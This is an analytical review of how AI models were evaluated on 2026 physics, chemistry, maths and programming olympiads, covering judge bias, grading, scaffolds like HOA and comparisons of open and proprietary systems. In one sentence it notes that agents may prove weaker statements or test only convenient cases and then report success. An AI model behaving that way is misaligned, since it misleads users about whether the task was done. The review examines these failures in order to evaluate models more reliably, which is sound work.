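| Judge | Problem shown as | IPhO 2026, out of 30 | IChO 2026, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | images | 29.75 | 56.0 |
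| Gemini 3.1 Pro | images | 28.75 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | images | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | images | 28.25 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | text | 27.75 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | text | 28.1 | 54.8 |

The choice of judge moved the physics score by up to two marks. Among the four judges that saw images, pairs of judges differed by an average of 1.7% of the available marks. Each judge was more consistent with itself, giving identical marks all three times on 82 to 88 of the 91 questions.

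These figures probably overstate the judges' reliability on ordinary scripts. Every judge gave the answers over 90% of the marks, so most questions must have been easy to grade. Judges have more room to disagree about a script that is half right, and the study did not test one.

A further concern is that a Gemini model judges a ranking that Gemini models lead. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured whether judges favour their own answers even when they mark against fixed criteria. They compared how often a judge wrongly passes a criterion in its own answers and in those of unrelated models:

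bias ratio = wrong passes for its own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers,

where both are shares of the criteria that the answers really fail. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of everyone else's, the ratio is 1.5. On programming tasks, where tests settle whether an answer is right, most of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On a medical benchmark, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

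The bias can extend to related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did.

None of these results measures Gemini's bias on olympiad papers, and the six-judge experiment gives mixed evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own physics answers the highest total of any judge, but it gave its chemistry answers the lowest total among the judges that saw images. Because all the answers came from one model, the experiment can't show whether Gemini would have graded answers from GPT-5.5 or Claude as generously.

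Two other results suggest that bias does not explain all of Gemini's lead. The three Gemini models also took the top three places in biology, where no LLM judge was involved, and GPT-5.5 beat them on the four 2026 exams with Gemini as judge. A panel of judges from several companies would still be safer. Pombal and colleagues found that majority votes reduced the bias but did not remove it. Artificial Analysis divides the marking criteria for one of its tests among models from three companies, and each criterion always goes to the same judge.

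### Why chemical structures are hard to grade

IChO questions often ask for a drawing of a molecule. A model that answers in words must specify which atoms are joined, where the double bonds are and, if the question requires it, how the groups are arranged in space. Its description may fit several molecules, and a lenient judge can credit it with the right one by filling in details that the model never gave. Zhao and colleagues therefore instruct the judge to score only what the answer states.

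The medallists were also strict about this. In one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro described partly reasonable reactions but used a skeleton with the wrong arrangement of rings. It received no marks for three of the compounds because the graders could not follow a consistent path through its wrong structures. In physics, by contrast, graders sometimes gave GPT-5 credit for describing a drawing clearly in words.

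The models themselves also do worst on structures. Across the benchmark, they earned 34.7% of the marks on stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, compared with 78.4% on physical chemistry.

Zhao and colleagues tested four judges on 50 selected answers about structures that the medallists had already marked. The judges gave at least half a point too much on 5, 8, 9 and 21 of the answers. A judge that overmarks 42% of answers would be a poor choice for an organic chemistry exam, although Zhao and colleagues describe all four as close to the experts.

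A program can avoid the problem if the model writes its structure in SMILES, the text notation that SciAgent also uses. For *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025), chemistry experts redrew the official structures and exported them as SMILES, and a program checks whether the atoms and bonds match. The program ignores spatial arrangement when the question does. But a program that only checks for an exact match can't award consequential marks, and the model has to write SMILES without errors, which no contestant has to do.

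### Images and descriptions by subject

In Zhao and colleagues' image test, models scored nearly the same overall with images as with descriptions, but the gap varied by subject. The test had four questions per subject, and each of the twelve models answered every question four times in each condition.

| Subject | Original image | Description | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 78.8% | 81.6% | 55.5% |
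| Chemistry | 53.7% | 48.7% | 17.7% |
| Biology | 85.8% | 85.0% | 76.5% |

Only chemistry showed a clear advantage for images over descriptions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 9.6 points. In physics, descriptions did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Biology scores fell least without the figure, perhaps because models can eliminate options or guess on closed questions.

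How well this result applies elsewhere depends on the quality of the descriptions. Zhao and colleagues tested careful, audited descriptions, whereas a scaffold such as PhysicsMinions relies on what its own model extracts from the figure.

The way Zhao and colleagues produced the descriptions adds to the risk that they contain hints. In the benchmark's general conversion process, the prompt included the official answer, the solution and the marking scheme along with the question. For the 2026 papers, it included only the question pages. If the descriptions in the image test came from the general process, they may have been more useful than ones written without the solution.

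### Repeated runs and GPT-5.5's two scores

To measure variation, Zhao and colleagues ran three models several times on the 2026 IPhO and IChO exams, and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded each run separately.

| Model | IPhO 2026: average and standard deviation | IPhO: highest minus lowest | IChO 2026: average and standard deviation | IChO: highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.75 ± 0.00 | 0.00 | 54.8 ± 0.8 | 1.50 |
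| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.75 ± 1.00 | 2.00 | 53.7 ± 0.9 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.75 ± 1.32 | 2.50 | 46.5 ± 2.6 | 4.95 |

The paper gives the number of runs as three in one place and five in another. Three is much more likely, because the standard deviation of three numbers is always between 50% and 58% of their range, and all the non-zero values in the table fit this pattern. With so few runs, the standard deviations are only rough estimates.

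GPT-5.5 was perfectly consistent in physics partly because the exam was easy. Six of the fourteen models scored exactly 29.75 in the main results. They may all have lost the same quarter of a mark, which would suggest something unusual in one question or in how the judge marked it.

GPT-5.5 has two different scores for part-by-part prompting on the 2025 physics paper, 25.63 in the comparison of prompting formats and 22.08 in the main results. The scores must come from different answers, different marking or both. The spread between runs helps to assess this discrepancy.

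Chance alone could produce a gap of 3.55 marks, but is not very likely to. If GPT-5.5's scores varied as much as Claude Opus 4.7's, with a standard deviation of 1.32, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.32 × √2, or 1.87. A gap at least this large would then occur about 6% of the time.

A change of judge could explain part of the gap, since the six judges differed by up to two marks on a single physics script. But a harsher judge throughout the main results would not explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher there on the Chinese Physics Olympiad than in the other part-by-part comparison.

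The figures could also explain the gap, because the main results used descriptions of them for this exam. If the prompting comparison used images, GPT-5.5 may have understood those better than the descriptions, although the average model in the image test did not. Reasoning effort may also have differed. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, that setting changed GPT-5.2's score by 9.6 points out of 100, and the gap here of 3.55 marks out of 30 is about 12%. Most plausibly, the scores come from two separate runs with somewhat different settings, and chance added to the gap. The saved answers and settings from both runs would show which differences mattered.

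Until then, each score can safely be compared only with others from the same table. Comparing the main result of 22.08 with the whole-problem score of 20.80 would shrink the apparent benefit of part-by-part prompting from 4.8 marks to 1.3. The discrepancy between the two part-by-part scores also changes the medal, because Zhao and colleagues' gold threshold of 23.4 lies between them.

### A separate ranking for scaffolded systems

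Zhao and colleagues argue that systems with tools, web search or verifiers belong in a separate ranking. A score for such a system also measures how well its developers organised the model calls, so it can't show which underlying model reasons better. The researchers' protocol needs only ordinary requests to each model, which makes it easier for others to repeat.

The argument is sound for comparing models, but the boundary is not entirely clear, because dividing a problem into parts and resending empty answers are also ways of organising calls. Zhao and colleagues can divide the problems without another model because the examiners have already numbered the parts. Research problems have no such numbering, so a scaffold would have to find the steps itself. Someone choosing a system for research would need the scaffolded ranking, with the number of calls and tokens reported beside each score.

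## Humanize Olympiad Agents on the 2026 olympiads

Humanize Olympiad Agents (HOA) would belong in the separate ranking for scaffolded systems that Zhao and colleagues propose. Zhang and colleagues released HOA in October 2026 and tested it on that year's IMO, IPhO, IChO and IOI problems, comparing its scores with those of a single agent with tools. With HOA, the open-weight model Kimi K3 rose from 65.0% to 97.1% on the chemistry exam and from 400 to a perfect 600 in programming. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, gained only 2.0 percentage points in chemistry with HOA.

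### The worker, the reviewer and the verifier

HOA splits the work on a problem between separate agent sessions, each with its own conversation and tools. One session, the worker, writes a solution and revises it over many rounds. If it identifies a missing fact or method, it can send a specific query to a wiki, which returns a few records with their sources.

Another session, the reviewer, compares the finished candidate with the original problem. It cannot see the worker's reasoning or conversation, because it might then accept the worker's assumptions. It also cannot edit the candidate. For each objection, it records the location, the type of error, the evidence and the smallest change that would fix the error. The worker must address every objection, and the rounds continue until the reviewer accepts the candidate or the budget runs out.

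The reviewer also looks for answers to the wrong question. An agent may prove a weaker statement than the problem requires, or test a program only on convenient cases, and then report success.

The verifier is a program rather than a model. In mathematics, it is Comparator, which checks proofs written in the formal language Lean. It confirms that the submitted theorem matches the assigned one, rejects proofs that rely on forbidden assumptions, and then checks the logic. In programming, the worker and reviewer write test cases and run the code. In physics, other agents first turn the problem into a Lean theorem, and a reviewer rejects any version that leaves out a physical law or assumes the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable program for chemistry.

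The reviewer is only partly independent, because a separate session of the same model can miss the same errors as the worker. This happened at IMO 2026, when NVIDIA's verifiers scored two proofs too high.

### A wrong power of π

Zhang and colleagues plan to add full records of representative runs to the final version of their paper. A closely related system shows what a rejected round looks like. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, follow a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) through these steps:

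1. A model solves the problem in ordinary language. It derives π⁷ where the correct expression is π⁶.
2. A second model writes the problem and the proposed answer as a Lean statement. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, and a judge model checks that it matches the original question.
3. A third model tries to prove the statement, using the written solution as its plan. Lean rejects the proof and returns an error message.
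4. The judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. A coding error would go back to the third model, with the solution unchanged. This error is mathematical, so the first model receives its old solution, the failed proof and the error message.
5. The first model derives the expression again, and the revised solution goes through the same checks.

In HOA, the reviewer makes the diagnosis in step 4, and the worker carries out the repair.

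Leang and colleagues also tested whether revising a proof with this feedback works better than starting again. On 30 AIME problems, revision solved all 30 and fresh proof attempts solved 29. On IMO 2026, revision produced verified proofs of all six problems, after an average of 5.7 mathematical corrections each, while 8 to 16 fresh attempts per problem solved only one. If a single attempt almost never succeeds, a dozen more will rarely help, but the model can use an error message to find a proof it would otherwise have missed.

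### A direct call, one agent or several sessions

Zhang and colleagues compared three levels of scaffolding. At the lowest level, a bare model answers a direct call. At the middle level, a single agent can read files, run code and check its intermediate results. At the highest level, several sessions work through HOA's rounds of solving and review. The table shows how many problems each solved from two sets of 50, one from Physics Cup, an online physics competition, and one from PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems that require a proof in Lean.

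| Model | Physics Cup: direct call | Physics Cup: one agent | Physics Cup: several sessions | PutnamBench: direct call | PutnamBench: one agent | PutnamBench: several sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 41 | 44 | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 37 | 42 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 24 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 | 35 | 39 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

On Physics Cup, the four models together solved 122 problems with direct calls, 147 as single agents and 165 with several sessions. Tools therefore account for 25 of the 43 extra solutions, and coordination for the other 18. HOA has no wiki for physics, so reference pages did not contribute to these gains.

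The gain from coordination is small for any one model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 41 problems as a single agent and 44 with coordination. Even if the 44 included all of the original 41, the two setups would differ on only three problems, and chance alone would make all three favor the same setup a quarter of the time. The improvement across all four models is more convincing evidence that coordination helps.

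The PutnamBench results differ, although Zhang and colleagues call them provisional. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from tools, while almost all of Kimi K3's came from coordination. Part of the reason may be that the single agent runs in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Cline, which makes a rival coding agent, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) that it had to fix faults in how its own harness handled tool calls before it could trust models' IMO scores. If Kimi K3 had similar trouble in Codex, some of HOA's gain came from making up for failures that a better-suited harness would have avoided.

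### Results on four exams

For the olympiads, the single agent was again Codex, with the /Goal setting. Codeforces, a programming contest site, scored the IOI programs on hidden tests. An LLM judge marked the physics and chemistry answers against the official marking schemes, and people checked its marks. An IMO problem counted only if Comparator accepted a Lean proof. Each table cell gives the single agent's score, then HOA's.

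| Model | IOI, out of 600 | IMO, problems solved | IPhO, out of 30 | IChO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 562 → 600 | 6 → 6 | 30 → 30 | 87.8 → 97.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 400 → 600 | 4 → 6 | 30 → 30 | 65.0 → 97.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 347 → 411 | 4 → 4 | 28.4 → 28.8 | 58.7 → 60.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 249 → 428 | 2 → 4 | 28.3 → 29.9 | 54.8 → 58.8 |

The paper prints GLM-5.3's chemistry gain as 4.8, but the two scores differ by 4.0.

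The gold line at IOI 2026 was 361.12 points, and the best contestant scored 498.27. Kimi K3 was above the gold line even as a single agent, and HOA raised DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 above it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes Ultra-CC, a system that worked during the contest under the contestants' rules, without internet access, and scored 535.4 using up to 760 GPUs. HOA's perfect scores of 600 are higher, but they came after the contest, and Zhang and colleagues report neither a time limit nor the number of submissions.

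IPhO 2026 provides almost no evidence about HOA because the exam was too easy for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 already had full marks as single agents, and the other two models had fewer than two marks to gain. Several bare models in *ScienceArena* were a quarter of a mark short of full marks. GLM-5.3 recovered 1.6 of its missing 1.7 marks, but the six judges that Zhao and colleagues compared differed by more than that, up to two marks, on a single IPhO 2026 script. Physics Cup is more informative because even the best single agent left nine of the 50 problems unsolved.

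### Why some models gained so much more

The next table gives the share of missing marks or problems that HOA recovered. A dash means the single agent already had full marks.

| Model | IOI | IMO | IPhO | IChO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | – | – | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 100% | – | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 0% | 25% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 50% | 94% | 9% |

In HOA's chemistry results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 had the most room to improve but gained the least, so room to improve cannot explain those results. It does explain some other scaffold results well. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared their own multi-session scaffold with each model provider's coding agent on IMO 2026 proofs written in ordinary language. GLM 5.2 gained 11.3 points out of 42, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0, and Claude Fable 5 had no room to gain.

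The quality of the feedback probably matters more. In programming, an agent can run its code and see it fail. With feedback from the official grader, Ultra-CC raised its average on IOI 2025 from 343.9 to 502.0 points over five rounds of submission and correction. On problems from the ICPC, a university contest that reports only whether a program passed, its average rose from 9.0 to 9.6 solved problems and then stopped improving. The paper suggests that the IOI's separate scores for each subtask give a model more information. HOA's agents write their own tests, so a weaker model may also write tests that miss its mistakes.

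In chemistry, the worker has no comparable check for whether it has drawn the wrong product. The reviewer has to recognise the error, which takes much the same knowledge as avoiding it. If DeepSeek V4 Pro passes wrong structures nearly as often as right ones when it reviews its own work, more rounds add cost without improving the answer. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often their reviewers accept wrong solutions or reject right ones.

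The wiki might have made up for missing knowledge, but a worker consults it only after identifying a gap, so a model that is confidently wrong about a reaction would not look it up. Kimi K3 may be better at identifying gaps, or at applying a page once it has found one. DeepSeek V4 Pro may also have been unable to use the drawings on the chemistry exam paper, since Zhao and colleagues gave it only text. Zhao and colleagues' score for the same model conflicts with Zhang and colleagues', which is another reason not to conclude much from a gain of 2.0.

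With HOA, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 313 points to 189 at the IOI but grew from 33.0 percentage points to 38.4 in chemistry.

### How much credit the workflow deserves

Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of a system's capability comes from its workflow, not just its base model. Kimi K3's results are the strongest support for this. With HOA, it scored 38 points higher at the IOI and 9.3 percentage points higher in chemistry than GPT-5.6 Sol did as a single agent. Kimi K3's weights did not change, so something in the added system caused the difference.

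That could be due to the review, the wiki, the fresh sessions or the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-session runs use more computation than the single agent, but they give no token counts or running times for the olympiads. They do report a longer comparison on 100 research-level theorems from Lean-Eval, in which GPT-5.6 ran for 150 hours as a single agent and 150 hours with HOA. The single agent solved 34 problems and made no further progress after about 30 hours, while HOA kept finding proofs and solved 63.

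This is good evidence that a single agent cannot turn unlimited time into proofs. The budgets were still unequal, because the published curves count only the worker's time and HOA also uses computation for its reviewers. One long run was also not the best use of a single agent's 150 hours, since five fresh runs of 30 hours each might have solved problems on which it got stuck. Hasan and colleagues start every round of their scaffold in a new session because models use the information in a long, crowded conversation unevenly. Magenta's IMO results suggest that restarts without feedback would not have been enough, at least for the small model that Leang and colleagues used.

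In chemistry, HOA also had a wiki that agents compiled before the evaluation from textbooks, online references and olympiad problems outside the test set. It covers reactions, formulas and laboratory procedures, as well as common problem types and solution patterns. IChO contestants cannot bring such a reference into the exam, and the single agent in the comparison did not have the wiki either. Kimi K3's rise of 32.1 percentage points therefore combines the effects of open-book access and review. Zhang and colleagues list a single agent with the wiki and verifier as a configuration but report no olympiad score for it. Running that agent, and HOA without the wiki, on the chemistry paper would separate the two effects.

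Large gains are possible without reference material. HOA has no wiki for programming because Zhang and colleagues judged that the models already had the knowledge the IOI requires. HOA still raised Kimi K3's score by 200 points, to full marks.

In mathematics, HOA adds to its wiki as it works. When it solves a problem, an agent extracts the main theorem and any reusable lemmas, which later runs can cite without proving them again. In one Lean-Eval problem about an algebraic structure called G₂, the worker found three such results and built its final proof on them. Mathematicians also reuse earlier results, but this means that a score can depend on which problems came first. HOA solved 251 of Lean-Eval's 304 problems. If those 304 include the 100 problems in the timed comparison, it solved 63% of the 100 and 92% of the rest. The growing wiki could explain the difference, as could longer or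 repeated runs.

Exposure to the answers is a smaller worry. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2026 exams as free of leakage, but say in their limitations that they cannot rule out contamination. The IPhO and IChO theory exams dated from 8 and 15 July, about three months before the HOA paper appeared. The single agent and HOA used the same models, so anything the models had memorised should have helped both. The paper does not state whether the agents could search the web. If they could, HOA's longer runs would have given it more opportunity to find solutions online.

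### Six Lean proofs and an IMO gold medal

IMO contestants write in ordinary language and can get partial credit for incomplete proofs. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a solution without an accepted Lean proof earned nothing. The gold cutoff in 2026 was 29 points and four complete solutions are worth 28, so a system needed five for gold under this rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 both missed gold with HOA.

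Partial credit can change which medal a system earns. Cline had DeepSeek V4 Pro write its IMO 2026 proofs in ordinary language, with no tool except one for submitting them. LLM graders gave it 30 points, enough for gold, but only three proofs earned the full seven points. The other nine points came from incomplete proofs. Cline also kept the best score on each problem from several attempts, so the 30 is generous. Official graders placed the Nemotron system of Moshkov and colleagues one point above the gold line. Without the two single points it received for partial progress, it would have fallen one point below the line.

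The formal rule also tests whether a model can write valid Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) formalised 60 olympiad-style problems to compare Lean proofs with proofs in ordinary language. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 55.2% on the basic problems and 17.6% on the advanced ones in ordinary language. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to write Lean, solved only 20.0% and 3.3%, even with 128 attempts at each problem. Giving it a correct ordinary-language proof to translate left both figures unchanged, so writing valid Lean was the main obstacle for a model without a scaffold.

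A scaffold can help a lot with that obstacle. Kung and colleagues' system splits a theorem into lemmas, sends Lean's error messages back to the model and stores the lemmas it has proved. With the same Gemini model, it solved 83.3% of the basic problems and 56.7% of the advanced ones. HOA raised Kimi K3 from four formal IMO proofs to six, and it too may have improved the model's Lean more than its mathematics. Cline's graders gave Kimi K3 four and three points on the two problems it did not fully solve in ordinary language, so it probably needed help with the mathematics as well on those.

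Formal checking also makes repeated attempts more valuable. A system that has written 100 proofs in ordinary language still has to guess which one is right. With a fixed Lean statement, the checker can identify a valid proof without any official marks, so best-of-N equals pass@N. The system can keep trying for days and stop when a proof passes, whereas a contestant never gets that signal.

A formal proof removes most doubts about marking, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. The remaining risk is that the Lean statement does not match the original problem. Leang and colleagues tested a system that writes its own Lean statements. Without a judge to compare those statements with the original questions, the system produced verified proofs for 11 of 30 AIME problems, and five of those certified a wrong answer. With the judge, it produced verified proofs for 19, all with the right answer.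 HOA's IMO result is less exposed to this risk, because Zhang and colleagues used fixed statements prepared by Axiom Math, a company that builds its own theorem prover.

Translating a problem into Lean can change its difficulty, even when the translation is faithful. Many olympiad problems ask the contestant to determine a value and then prove it correct. A Lean version can leave the value blank for the system to find, or include it in the theorem so that the system only has to prove it. Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems that year asked for a value to be determined. He argued that AI developers who report Lean results should agree on a common set of statements, since their scores are otherwise hard to compare.

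A verified proof does not guarantee a readable solution either. Leang and colleagues found that the explanation in ordinary language, which is all that IMO graders see, sometimes fell short of the Lean proof beside it. They added another judge to detect such cases.

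## Comparing open-weight and proprietary systems

With HOA, the open-weight model Kimi K3 came within 0.1 percentage points of GPT-5.6 Sol on the IChO 2026 paper. As single agents, the two models were 22.8 points apart. How an open-weight model compares with a proprietary one depends heavily on the software around each of them. It also depends on details that published scores often omit, such as which company ran the model.

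### Four comparisons

Claims about open-weight and proprietary AI rest on four kinds of comparison, which answer different questions.

| Comparison | Question | Example | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bare models | Which model does better without help? | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on four 2026 exams | 87.8% | 93.3% |
| Two systems | Which complete system does better? | Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on IChO 2026, both with HOA | 97.1% | 97.2% |
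| An open-weight system and a bare proprietary model | Can a scaffold make up for a weaker model? | P1-VL with PhysicsMinions and GPT-5.2 on HiPhO | 40.9 marks | 40.6 marks |
| Two systems at equal cost | What does a given budget buy? | none from the olympiads | – | – |

The bare-model scores come from Zhao and colleagues. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 82.9 to 92.4 for DeepSeek and 91.0 to 95.9 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 received the original pages, while DeepSeek received descriptions of the figures.

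Evaluators who compare two systems can put both models in one scaffold or give each model the scaffold that suits it. The choice can change which system scores higher. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each system would have won a medal in 22 past machine-learning competitions. In the paper's own scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of the competitions and the open-weight GLM-5.3 in 72.7%. With commercial coding agents, Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code for GLM-5.3, the two percentages swapped. The gap is a single competition and each figure comes from one run, so these results are little evidence that either system is better.

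The third comparison is the most common in announcements about open-weight systems. Zhang and colleagues say that HOA lets open-weight models match or surpass "standalone closed-source agents". Their standalone agent had tools, so they are comparing a system with more scaffolding to one with less. Such a result shows that people without access to the best proprietary model can still reach its score. As with P1-VL and GPT-5.2, it does not show that the open-weight model itself is as good. GenCluster's gold-level IOI result fits none of the four types because it compares an open-weight system with students.

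An equal-cost comparison gives each system the same budget, however it is spent. Suppose a proprietary model costs $1 per problem and solves 60% of problems, while an open-weight model costs 10 cents and solves 40%. For $1, the open-weight model can make seven attempts, with 30 cents left for choosing among them. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being right on every problem, at least one is right 97% of the time. A selection rule that picks a right answer in 80% of those cases raises the score to 78%. But if the model solves the same 40% of problems every time, the extra attempts add nothing and the proprietary model stays ahead. Most of the olympiad studies publish too little about tokens and prices for readers to make this comparison.

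### Ranking systems or ranking models

The argument for ranking whole systems is that people use them. A company planning to run an open-weight model inside a checking loop needs the score of that combination. Someone who wants to know the most AI can do needs the score of the strongest available system, whatever its components. Similarly, for tests of coding agents, Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of current AI.

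The main objection is that a good scaffold can hide how much the model contributes. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own benchmark, which asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched successive pages of records, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On the published leaderboard, two frontier models each scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

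The team then ran seven models on one task. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted byte-for-byte identical data. When the models had to make the decisions themselves and the team compared their records with the true ones, four scored 1.0, one scored 0.4 and two scored 0.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude from this that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the claim is about. Otherwise, they say, evaluators should let the model make those decisions or attribute the score to the whole system. Olympiad scaffolds leave far more to the model than this one did, because the model still has to do the physics or write the proof. But in PhysicsMinions, for example, software decides when a solution has passed enough checks, while a model without a scaffold has to decide for itself when it is finished.

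Zhao and colleagues' separate rankings would keep the two kinds of score apart, but they wouldn't show why one system beat another. To find out why, evaluators need to test every model both without a scaffold and in each scaffold. These tests also show whether a scaffold helps the open-weight model more than it helps the proprietary one.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 2026 chemistry paper

Scores in a grid are comparable only if they come from the same test. Combining DeepSeek V4 Pro's IChO 2026 scores from two studies, for example, would misleadingly suggest that tools made it much worse. It earned 48.98 out of 60 (81.6%) as a bare model in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it scored 58.7 out of 100 as a single agent with tools and 60.7 out of 100 with HOA.

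The scores first need to be put on one scale. The 60 marks are for the theory paper, and HOA's scores out of 100 are almost certainly percentages of that paper, although Zhang and colleagues have put off listing the problems and maximum marks until their final version. The full olympiad also has 100 marks, 60 for theory and 40 for laboratory work, but HOA's scores can't be on that scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.2 with HOA, which would have to include at least 37.2 laboratory marks, and a model without apparatus can't do laboratory work.

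On that reading, the bare model earned 81.6%, the single agent 58.7% and HOA 60.7%. The last two scores equal 35.2 and 36.4 out of 60 theory marks. Zhao and colleagues apply the 2025 gold line of 36.6 to the 2026 paper. By that standard, DeepSeek clears gold by 12 marks in one study and just misses it in the other.

The next table uses Zhao and colleagues' experiments to show how much several differences between the studies could matter in chemistry.

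| Difference | Measured effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choice among six judges, for one strong script | up to 4.4 |
| Repeated runs of the same model | up to 8.3 between highest and lowest |
| One part at a time instead of a whole problem, on IChO 2025 | 0.8 to 17.6, average 7.6 |
| No information about the figure, on questions that need one | 31 |
| **Gap to explain** | **21 to 23** |

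Several of the smaller effects could together explain the gap, but only if they all changed the scores in the same direction. Missing figures alone could explain most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek written descriptions of the figures, which Gemini 3.1 Pro produced from the question pages and reviewers corrected where necessary. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how a text-only model received the chemistry drawings.

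In Zhao and colleagues' image test, models without an image description lost nearly two-thirds of their marks in chemistry. To produce the gap, questions that need a figure would have to carry about 44% of the exam's marks if DeepSeek lost the same proportion, or about 74% if it lost the same 31 points on each such question. A 44% share is quite possible for a chemistry exam full of molecular structures.

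Other models provide a further check. The studies tested different versions of GPT and GLM, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | IPhO 2026, bare | IPhO 2026, single agent | IChO 2026, bare | IChO 2026, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 100% | 91% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 95% | 82% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1, then GLM-5.3 | 99% | 94% | 81% | 55% |

The two studies' results roughly agree for physics and for GPT in chemistry, but they differ for DeepSeek and GLM in chemistry. Both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 were text-only in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so this pattern would be expected if they never received the drawings. A generally stricter judge would have lowered GPT's score too, although GPT's answers may have left less room for interpretation.

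Kimi K3 fits this pattern less well. It scored only 65.0% as a single agent but 97.1% with HOA, so it must have had the information it needed in at least one of the two setups. Problems with Codex, the single-agent harness, might explain Kimi K3's low score and partly explain DeepSeek's.

The three scores are therefore poor evidence that tools harm DeepSeek. Within Zhang and colleagues' study, where conditions were more alike, going from one agent to HOA added 2.0 points. The conflict matters more for the comparison with proprietary models. DeepSeek trails GPT by about 10 points in one study and 29 in the other, and much of the difference may come from which models had the molecules in a form they could read. An evaluator may reasonably count a model's inability to read images as a weakness, but the smaller gap is more useful to someone who could add an image-reading model to the system.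 Running bare DeepSeek on Zhang and colleagues' version of the exam paper, with and without descriptions, would show which explanation is right.

### Parallel attempts inside a product

Evaluators comparing bare models need to know that each model is bare, which can be uncertain with a proprietary service. Google's Deep Think and the Pro modes of OpenAI's GPT models spend more computation on an answer than the standard versions, and the companies have described both as working in parallel. The service may write several solutions and combine them or pick one before it replies. Because the evaluator sends one request and receives one answer, they may record a single attempt.

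In the earlier best-of-N example, four attempts and a fairly good selection rule raised a model's score from 30% to 61%. If a proprietary service did this without showing it, an evaluator who compared the service's score with that of a single attempt by an equally good open-weight model would conclude that the proprietary model is twice as good. Giving the open-weight model four attempts and a similar selection rule would remove the gap.

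It is fair to test Deep Think or a Pro mode, but their scores should be compared with those of other systems, and an open-weight model in the same comparison should also have a scaffold. In the earlier results for IPhO 2025, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 26.3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.2, but the two scores come from different studies, so the 1.1-mark difference doesn't measure the effect of the extra computation.

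Outsiders can't easily tell how many times a proprietary service calls its model to answer a question. Response time is a poor guide because several attempts run in parallel need not take longer than one. The bill may be a better guide if the company charges for every token it generates, but a flat subscription fee is no help. Anyone can count the calls when the model is open-weight and the scaffold is published.

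### The company that runs the model

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and they don't all get the same results from them. Epoch AI ran several of these models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It changed only the hosting company and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied with the host, some more than others. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in such tests, especially for open models.

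Some of the causes are host failures, such as rejecting requests when too many arrived at once or returning empty or incomplete answers. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and counted it as wrong if the errors continued, so a busy server lowered the model's score. Epoch AI used this rule to test the hosts, but it normally resolves such errors before reporting its published benchmark results.

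Other faults are harder to notice because the model still returns an answer. Some hosts set a lower token limit than they advertised. Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch AI sent through an intermediary, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who tested only the high setting would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

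Hosts also did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3. Developers and hosts usually fix such bugs over time, but evaluators want to test models on release. The first published comparisons may therefore underrate a new open-weight model. The two-hour timeout that cut off some of Kimi-K2-Thinking's answers in the P1 team's results could have had a similar effect.

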